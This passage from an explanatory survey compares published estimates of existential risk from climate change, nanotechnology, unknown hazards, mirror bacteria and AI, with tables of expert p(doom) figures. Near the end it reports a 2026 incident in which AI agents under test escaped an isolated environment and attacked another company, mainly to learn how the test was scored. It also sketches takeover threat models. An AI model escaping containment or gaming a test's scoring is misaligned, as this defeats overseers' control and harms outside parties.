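Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have hardly studied the worst outcomes. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change in which only 9% had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports was about catastrophic climate change. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), they add that few studies in related fields consider human extinction as an outcome.

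Some of the research they cite is alarming. In the four main maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. By 2070, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today.

Kemp and colleagues give no probability of extinction. One scientist quoted by Science Media Centre (2022) said their paper offers no answers or new data yet. The paper's argument should make people less confident in an estimate as low as one in 100,000, but a gap in research can't show how much higher the estimate should be.

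Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, disagree that researchers neglect severe scenarios. They found that the highest-emission scenarios, which they consider implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent IPCC assessments. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat also uses a scenario they reject, in which the world relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. In a high-end scenario they find more plausible, warming reaches 2.1–3.5°C by 2100. Studies project economic damage from that warming of about 2–15% of world output, with people in most countries still richer than today.

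Burgess and colleagues also warn that fear of catastrophe can lead to bad policy, as when exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisations. Kemp and colleagues favour public deliberation as a safeguard, and in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* they deny that studying extreme risks conflicts with democratic climate action.

Their main answer, in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), is that a catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming. The outcome depends on emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. They calculate that even if each of these five has a 99% chance of turning out non-catastrophic, and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%:

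$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

The 99% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that a disaster in any one of the five is enough. If a catastrophe required disasters in all five, the same numbers would give a chance of one in ten billion. Kemp and colleagues add that the five aren't independent, but if disasters in all five always happened together, the chance would fall to 1%. They define a catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity along with severe disruption of systems such as food, which is far from extinction.

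The chance of extreme warming doesn't settle how likely extinction is. A reader of *Good news on climate change* commented that optimists and pessimists now disagree mostly about the damage from 2–4°C. Those who fear collapse at these temperatures think civilisation is so fragile that damage from crop failures and extreme weather could spread from one industry to another. Better estimates of climate sensitivity can't show whether they are right.

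### Climate change as a risk factor

Climate change could also be a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of a catastrophe with another immediate cause. Kemp and colleagues suggest that it could contribute to wars or outbreaks of disease, and that a damaged climate could prevent humanity from recovering after a nuclear war.

To measure a risk factor, compare the total risk with what it would be if the factor were absent:

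$$\text{effect of climate change} = P_{\text{total}} - P_{\text{total without climate change}}$$

Ord made this comparison in an interview, imagining a century in which climate change "wasn't an issue". He guessed that existential risk would fall by somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. Aird considers whether Ord meant a percentage of the total risk, which would be only 0.017–0.17 percentage points, but decides that Ord meant percentage points, because Ord described climate change as "maybe a bit bigger as a risk factor" than as a direct risk, a risk he had put at 0.1%.

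As with great-power war, a table of hazards doesn't list climate change's effect on other risks separately, because the entries for those risks already include it. Suppose international tension over the climate raises the risk from engineered pandemics from 3.0% to 3.3%, and the risk from artificial intelligence from 9.5% to 10%. Ord's table would look the same as it does now, with the extra 0.8 points counted under pandemics and artificial intelligence.

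You also can't add up the effects of several risk factors to get a total. If a war would happen only when a famine coincided with a dispute between great powers, preventing either one would prevent the war, so adding their effects would count the same risk twice. Beard and colleagues note that most studies deal with threats separately, although global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to limit the damage.

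Ord's estimate of the indirect effect is 100 to 1,000 times Halstead's. Part of his reasoning is that, without climate change, the altruists now working on it could turn to other problems, and governments could use their limited willingness to cooperate on those problems too. How much safer that would make the world depends on what they did instead.

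## Nanotechnology and hazards not yet known

Researchers have some evidence about how likely nuclear war and extreme warming are, but they know little about whether humanity would survive them. They know little about either the likelihood of a nanotechnology disaster or humanity's chances of surviving one, because the machines that people worry about do not exist. They don't know what events they would need to assess for hazards that nobody has thought of yet. People have still estimated the risks from nanotechnology and from unknown hazards, and the estimates differ widely.

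| Estimate | Nanotechnology | Unknown hazards | Outcome and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | No question; 4–7% left over for everything unlisted | Extinction by 2100 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | 0.1% | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century |
| Ord, 2020 | Part of a 2% entry for five hazards | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe within a century |

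### What people feared from nanotechnology

The nanotechnology estimates concern atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build products molecule by molecule. Much of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is instead very fine particles and coatings. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced atomically precise manufacturing to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes a tabletop factory that could make its own duplicate in an hour. If every copy did the same, and the materials and power lasted, one factory would become more than eight billion in 33 hours.

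Such factories could make weapons as easily as anything else. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* describes small groups quickly building large arsenals of drones, cruise missiles or entirely new weapons, and perhaps extracting and separating uranium for nuclear bombs. An arms race could be less stable than the nuclear stalemate because the arsenals would keep changing. If every country could make what it needed at home, world trade might collapse, which could lead to more wars.

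The more famous fear was "grey goo", tiny machines that escape and copy themselves until they have consumed the environment. Drexler had described this danger in his book, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper that largely withdrew it as an accident scenario. They argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. A factory that works only when its owner loads the materials and instructions can't spread on its own, so someone would have to build grey goo deliberately. Drexler still accepted that grey goo is physically possible.

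This argument does not apply to weapons, because a factory that does only what its operators direct can still make missiles. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. The 2008 survey medians are consistent with his view, since they put nanotechnology weapons at ten times as likely to cause extinction as a nanotechnology accident.

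### Did the evidence change, or only the attention?

Sandberg and Bostrom don't report why participants ranked nanotechnology weapons level with superintelligent AI. One possible reason is that both seem harder to contain than nuclear weapons. The need for large industrial plants, which other countries can watch, limits the number of nuclear warheads, but software and self-copying factories have no such obvious limit. Participants disagreed about whether to avoid funding technologies such as nanotechnology and AI or to start crash programmes so that the right people got them first.

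Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, seven years later, is 500 times lower than the survey's 5%. They put the chance of a nanotechnology disaster severe enough to risk permanent collapse at 0.8%, which is 12.5 times lower than the survey's median of 10% for a billion deaths from nanotechnology weapons. The two disasters aren't identical, but they are close enough for a rough comparison. The remaining factor of 40 comes from the chance of extinction after such a disaster, which is 50% based on the survey medians and little more than 1% based on Pamlin and Armstrong's figures.

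They expected survival because they thought nanotechnology would probably cause extinction only if civilisation collapsed first and the survivors then failed to rebuild and succumbed to something else. Weapons that stayed active could make rebuilding harder, but working factories could make it easier. They thought it very unlikely that every proposed route to the technology would fail. They list the 2008 survey among the five sources for their estimate but don't show how they got from the survey's 5% to their own 0.01%.

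Ord's figure for nanotechnology alone must be below 2%, whereas the 2008 survey's combined figure for nanotechnology weapons and accidents was 5.5%. His figure for AI, by contrast, is twice the survey's.

The 2004 paper can't explain this fall, because it came out before the survey and mainly concerned accidents. Lack of progress is a more likely explanation. Chemists have learned to build molecular machines and design new proteins, work that won Nobel Prizes in 2016 and 2024, but as of 2026 no publicly known machine resembles the tabletop factory. That is some evidence against an early arrival, but not much against an arrival by 2100. If someone in 2008 thought the catastrophe equally likely in each of the following 92 years, 12 years without it would lower a 5% estimate to about 4.4%, and 18 would lower it to about 4%. The fall would be larger for anyone who had expected the factories by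 2020.

Some of the risk may also now be counted in the AI row. Pamlin and Armstrong point out that an AI could use nanotechnology to gain power, and could also make nanotechnology weapons harder to stop. Someone who expects a hostile AI to build the machines would count the resulting catastrophe under AI. But the simplest explanation for most of the change is that AI advanced quickly and nanotechnology didn't, so people who worry about future technology turned their attention to AI. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it gives no reason to think that molecular weapons would be less dangerous if somebody built them.

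### Subtracting the known hazards from a total

Humanity's long survival implies an upper limit on the risk from all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has identified. The tightest such limit is about 0.01% a century. Any large estimate of the risk from unknown hazards must therefore be about things people will make or do.

One way to estimate that risk is to start with a total and remove the hazards on the list. If they are independent:

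$$P_{\text{unknown}} = 1-\frac{1-P_{\text{total}}}{1-P_{\text{listed}}}$$

In the 2008 survey, the total risk was 19% and the listed risk was 15.6%, which leaves 4% for hazards not on the list. This remainder would vanish if the listed risk were about a fifth higher. It also includes familiar hazards that participants suggested adding, such as asteroids and climate disasters, so their estimate for hazards that nobody could name must have been lower than 4%.

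Subtracting the named hazards from a total is useful only if the total comes from somewhere other than the list. Ord's total roughly equals his entries combined, so subtracting the named ones would return the number he chose for the rest. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* suggests two independent sources for a total. One is reasoning from our own place in history, as in the doomsday argument. Simpson used that argument to get a 13% risk of extinction this century, but Ord's named hazards already come to 15%, which would leave about minus 2% for the rest. This impossible result arises because the total and the list come from different authors, who were estimating different outcomes.

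The other source is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens although they seem to have had many places to evolve. Perhaps intelligent species usually destroy themselves before they spread through the galaxy. If so, their rate of self-destruction would include causes we haven't imagined. Armstrong and Sandberg strengthened the puzzle in 2013 by arguing that an advanced civilisation could travel even between galaxies fairly easily. But life may be very rare, in which case the lack of visible aliens is no evidence that we are in danger. Even if most civilisations do destroy themselves, we can't tell from this lack whether they take a century or a million years.

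### Extrapolating from past discoveries

Another approach is to extrapolate from how often people have discovered new hazards. Pamlin and Armstrong note that many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people in the past, and infer that some future risks sound ridiculous now. They give no rate of discovery, but a rough calculation shows how the extrapolation would work.

A list of threats to humanity written in 1926 would probably have left out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, except perhaps as fiction. Ord puts the risks from these three at 0.1%, 3.3% and 10%, which combine to about 13%. If the next century brings three more hazards that are just as dangerous, their combined risk would be about four times his estimate for unforeseen risks.

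However, a new hazard usually takes decades to become dangerous. A forecaster in 1926 would have had to estimate the risk from the three hazards before 2026, most of which came from nuclear war. At Ord's rate of 0.1% a century for nuclear war, that risk was about 30 times lower than his 3.3%, though the Cold War may have been more dangerous than his rate suggests. The same three discoveries can therefore support an estimate of 0.1% or 13%, depending on how quickly new hazards become dangerous. We also can't infer from them whether the pace of discovery will stay the same.

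### Ord's one in 30

The remaining method is direct judgement, which Ord used to arrive at one in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for "unknown consequences" is 0.1%, about 33 times lower. Their only cited source is the 2008 survey, which had no question about unknown hazards, so the number must be largely their own judgement too. Pamlin told Broadly that this was almost the most difficult category to work with.

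The two entries don't cover quite the same things. Pamlin and Armstrong include hazards that people have already named but consider far-fetched, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, computer games so addictive that people die playing them, and signals that attract hostile aliens. Ord puts aliens in his separate 2% entry.

Despite the gap, both rank unknown hazards above familiar ones. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% is nearly three times the sum of all their other estimates except the one for AI. Ord's 3.3% is 11 times his combined figure for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage.

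In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord's estimates for unforeseen and other human-made risks were so high. One reader of the post found it hard to see how anything could kill people in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. This is a good objection to the claim that a pandemic could kill everyone, but a weaker one to Ord's number, which also covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. The main defence of these estimates, as with Ord's other high ones, is that most of the danger would come from technologies that don't exist yet.

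The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind a tiny probability may be larger than the probability itself, and Pamlin and Armstrong also apply this point to speculative hazards. If there are many such hazards, the chances of error could add up. But errors in separate theories don't necessarily make disaster more likely, and nobody knows how many hazards to count.

Ord's high entries look less odd as part of a pattern in his table. The hazards scientists understand best, such as asteroids, have the lowest estimates, and the poorly understood ones have the highest. This could be because new technologies really are more dangerous, or because evidence tends to lower estimates and hazards without evidence keep whatever number people first thought of. If the second explanation is right, many unforeseen risks would look much smaller once studied.

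A high estimate for unknown hazards is a reason to take precautions that would help in many different disasters. Some of the 2008 participants advised policymakers to prepare for categories of disaster instead of individual types, and to build refuges.

### Mirror bacteria as a test

None of these lists had an entry for mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scientists warn such bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

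According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, publicly called on 12 December 2024 for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. They argued that an accidental release could spread uncontrollably through people and ecosystems. Mirror bacteria are closer to grey goo than anything Drexler and Phoenix considered necessary for manufacturing, and the reassurance Drexler and Phoenix offered doesn't apply to them because bacteria reproduce without a factory or an owner.

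This seems to support Ord, since a possible threat to humanity became widely known less than five years after he published his table. But the idea was in print before anybody compiled the lists, though hardly anyone had examined it. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. A 2010 article in *WIRED* pointed out that it would have no predators or diseases to limit it.

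It is also unclear which entry should have covered this danger. Ord could count an infection that spreads among people as an engineered pandemic, and Pamlin and Armstrong mention in their entry for synthetic biology that a new organism might prove more dangerous than a modified virus. If the categories are broad enough, very few dangers count as unforeseen, so anyone who estimates unknown hazards has to say how different a danger must be from the listed ones to count as new.

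Such an entry can also be checked using the example of mirror bacteria. Suppose someone who accepts Ord's table decides that mirror bacteria pose a 0.5% risk. If the table already allowed enough for surprises, that 0.5% should come out of the entry for unforeseen risks or the one for engineered pandemics, and the total should stay about the same. If the total rises whenever somebody identifies a new hazard, the allowance was too small. Ord publicly reviewed his estimates ten months before the warning, so his review can't show which adjustment he would make.

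The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that the technology isn't feasible now and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* cites experts who expect it to take decades. But according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop it is growing and that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts. Even if it takes decades, it could arrive within the hundred years that Ord's estimates cover.

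The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have ruled out funding attempts to create mirror life or told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. The US National Academies held a workshop on the risks and benefits of the research and possible rules for it. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting early on slow measures, such as laws and treaties, and cautions against relying on countermeasures.

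If people usually recognised new hazards as early as they did with mirror bacteria, unforeseen risks would be less dangerous than a simple count of discoveries suggests. But people are most likely to find first the hazards that can be recognised decades ahead, so this case is little guide to a technology whose danger becomes clear only after somebody has built it.

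## Artificial intelligence: the largest entry in recent totals

Artificial intelligence is the largest single entry in most totals published since 2020. It accounts for 10 of the 16.7 percentage points in Ord's total and about half of the experts' 6% in the XPT. In the 2008 Oxford survey, it accounted for about a quarter of the 19% total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that humanity dies out or nearly dies out by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points.

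Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, because users can safely predict survival, knowing that points won't matter if everybody dies. This bias would lower the estimates for every cause of extinction, so it casts more doubt on the 5% total than on AI's share of it.

The AI entry is so large partly because the arguments for low estimates of other risks don't apply to AI. Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about any new technology, and a hostile AI could look for the people in remote places who would probably survive a nuclear war. Because the AI entry is so large, the totals are only as reliable as it is. If Metaculus users doubled their figure for AI and changed nothing else, their total would rise from 5% to about 8%.

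That entry rests on opinion. Beard and colleagues found that every AI source they reviewed relied at least partly on it. Splitting the risk into steps, as Fodor did to reach 0.05%, makes the opinions easier to examine but doesn't replace them. Growiec and Prettner use four steps:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that people build machines that outperform humans at every economically valuable task, $p_2$ is the chance that such machines then take over the important decisions, and $p_3$ is the chance that their goals conflict with human flourishing. $p_4$ is the chance that, if the goals are good at first, they later turn out wrong and the machines can't correct them.

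Someone who gives every step 50% gets a total of 19%. Someone who is certain that the technology will arrive, but gives the other steps 30%, 30% and 50%, gets 20%. The totals are close, but the first person thinks the technology may never arrive, while the second is relying on humans to stay in charge of it. Growiec and Prettner match chains like these to the totals given by famous people, but they chose the inputs themselves as illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities.

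### What AI researchers say when asked

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created*, the median researcher in the first round gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome that was "extremely bad, e.g. human extinction". This estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives.

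*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

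Other participants saw different wordings. A version limited to the next 100 years produced a mean of 14.4%. Another covered the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity's future and can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no participant gave contradictory answers. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

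The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance varied from 37.8% to 51.4% between versions of the question. AI Impacts called the answers consistent in a post that DailyAI reproduces. They do agree on the rough size of the risk, but the wording can still double the median. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* quotes Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, as saying that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact number.

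AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the results. The last column below gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

| Round | Median risk | Mean risk | Machines better at every task |
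|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (risk if human-level AI arrives) | 5% | – | 2061 |
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates the change in researchers' views. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%, perhaps at 5% again.

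Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the estimates. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the estimates.

A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which 83% of the AI Impacts participants considered a substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

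### Why the mean is so far above the median

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the 2023 survey. The 60% answer contributes 12 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. If it rose to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Lower answers couldn't offset this increase, because no answer can go below 0%.

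The real answers have the same lopsided shape. According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers in December 2024 were at or below 1%, half were at or below 10%, and a quarter were at or above 25%, some of them as high as 100%. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had answered at the top of their range, they would have contributed only nine points to the mean:

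$$\frac{1\% + 10\% + 25\%}{4} = 9\%$$

The most worried quarter must therefore supply more than half of the 18.3%, and their average answer must be at least 37%.

The median describes a typical researcher better than the mean does. If you have no view of your own and think every researcher is equally likely to be right, your probability should be the mean. But a few people who type 100% without much thought can move that mean a lot.

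### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, who work on or study AI. He found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. AI safety researchers rated the statement that we can always turn off misbehaving AIs at 1.3 on a five-point scale of agreement, while academics rated it 2.9.

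The clusters overlap, though. 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Many participants knew little about the ideas of AI safety, and the least worried knew least. Across the whole survey, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew nothing beyond the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. (Field's abstract claims that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match his own table.)

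Field suggests that this lack of familiarity influences how people judge the risk. But the reverse could easily be true, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from a single fellowship programme.

Kestin and Soares tested whether hearing the arguments changes people's estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, spoke at Harvard, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. The median estimate among 89 audience members rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered theirs.

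So exposure to the arguments can raise newcomers' estimates, at least in the short term. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In the XPT, where sceptics and worried experts argued for months, neither side changed its estimates much. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement among researchers, but it probably doesn't explain why people who know them well still disagree.

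### What individuals mean by "doom"

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", but the term has no fixed meaning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three outcomes the term can cover: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They point out that each needs its own argument, since people could lose control of the future and still live comfortably. They decline to give a probability for any of the three.

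Several researchers made public statements in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of the estimates in the table. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate comes from a BBC interview that International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda's comes from a series of video interviews that SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano's comes from Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

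| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
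| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "In the very near term" |

Williams and Irving may disagree less than it appears from their numbers, because Williams's unconditional estimate could be well below 50% if he thinks that regulation or a slowdown is likely. Hinton added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

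These people are not a representative sample. Palisade Research, which made the video interviews, acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun, put the risk near zero. Growiec and Prettner list LeCun's estimate as under 0.01%. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to making such estimates at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

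The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* got a similar spread even though it fixed the definition and the date. It asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Vague questions therefore can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

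### Copied numbers

People often drop an estimate's conditions when they repeat it. Hubinger's 10% estimate covered the next decade, to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which leaves little more than three years, and attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" rather than to Hubinger.

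Lists of p(doom) figures are worse, because they usually leave out the date, the horizon and the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while Growiec and Prettner give it as about 50%. Both cite the website of the campaign group PauseAI. Hinton may have given both figures at different times or for different questions, but a reader of either list can't tell. Grey and Segerie do warn that many experts specify no timeframe and that definitions of doom vary.

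Christiano appears in the same two lists at 46% and about 50%. He has also given a figure of 10%, which he said he "made up". Most estimates of this kind are made up in the same sense, though few people say so. This becomes a problem when a table lists a rough guess from a conversation next to a survey result.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was also 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The answers are not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the expert surveys.

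Estimates for much smaller disasters can also be mistaken for estimates of extinction risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 under business as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about one in 8,000, or cost more than $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median probability of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

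### Did the events of 2026 change the estimates?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored. People with high estimates had predicted this sort of behaviour, although it falls far short of killing anyone.

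The surveys above predate the attack, so they can't show whether it changed researchers' minds. AI Impacts collected its latest answers 19 months earlier, the Metaculus figure dates from March, and the Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in June. The rise in the AI Impacts median from 5% to 10% also came before the attack and accompanied a five-year shift in when researchers expected machines to outperform humans, so faster progress is a more plausible cause.

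Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a later poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. But Cybernews didn't ask for a probability of extinction, and it has no earlier poll to compare its results with.

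The personal statements have changed most clearly in their time horizons. Hubinger and Hinton spoke of a decade, Williams of three years and Christiano of the very near term, whereas most earlier estimates ran to 2100 or had no limit. A shorter horizon doesn't necessarily mean a higher total. Someone who has always put the risk at 10%, but now expects superhuman AI in 2030 instead of 2060, would now give a 10% risk within a decade without having become more pessimistic about the outcome.

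## How far apart the estimates are, and why

A copy of Aird's database converts eight published totals to a hundred years, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Estimate | Original figure | Century equivalent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2019 or 2020 | 1% over about 80 years | 1.25% | Existential catastrophe |
| Metaculus users, median in July 2019 | 1% by 2100 | 1.25% | Extinction |
| Leslie, 1996 | At least 30% over 500 years | 6.9% | Extinction |
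| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 17% | Existential catastrophe |
| Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% a year | 18.1% | Extinction |
| 2008 Oxford survey, median | 19% over 92 years | 20.5% | Extinction |
| Wells, 2009 | 0.3–0.4% a year | 29.6% | Extinction |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50% over 97 years | 51% | End of present civilisation |

The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, but the two figures are for different outcomes. Among the five estimates of extinction alone, the highest is 24 times the lowest.

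These factors also depend on which estimates the table includes. The database lists Gott but doesn't convert his estimate, because he gave an interval for humanity's lifetime instead of a probability for a fixed period. His rule implies about 0.05% a century when applied to years, and including that would raise the factor from 40 to about 1,000. The factors also depend on which average is used. When the Metaculus median was 1%, the mean was 8%, and using the mean would have put Metaculus above Leslie.

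Ord, Simpson and the 2008 survey all give estimates between 17% and 20.5%, although their methods have little in common. Their agreement is weak evidence that the true risk is near 18%. Ord's figure includes outcomes other than extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. Simpson's original result, 13% for the rest of this century, converts to 15%.

### Single hazards

Estimates for most single hazards differ much more than estimates of total risk. The table gives a low and a high figure for each hazard from the same database.

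| Hazard | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% (Ord) | 0.00013% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 1.3 |
| Climate change | 0.01% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 0.1% (Ord) | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 1% (2008 survey) | 200 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.00003% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 0.01% (Ord) | 300 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.0001% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 0.05% (2008 survey) | 500 |
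| Nanotechnology | 0.01% (Pamlin and Armstrong) | 5% (2008 survey) | 500 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.05% (Fodor) | 50% (the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris) | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.0002% (Fodor) | 3.3% (Ord) | 17,000 |

Estimates differ least for asteroids, because astronomers have a long record of impacts and know the orbits of most large objects. They differ most for engineered pandemics, because there is no record of anything comparable.

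Estimates of the risk from supervolcanoes differ by a factor of about 300, even though geologists have dated enormous eruptions going back millions of years. Published eruption frequencies differ by a factor of 65, which could explain most of that gap. The remaining factor of about five would then come from different views on whether humanity would recover.

Even the agreement between estimates of asteroid risk is partly luck. In 2022 the French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about one in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's estimate. He presumably thinks it would take a much larger asteroid to kill everybody, and the record of impacts can't show whether he is right.

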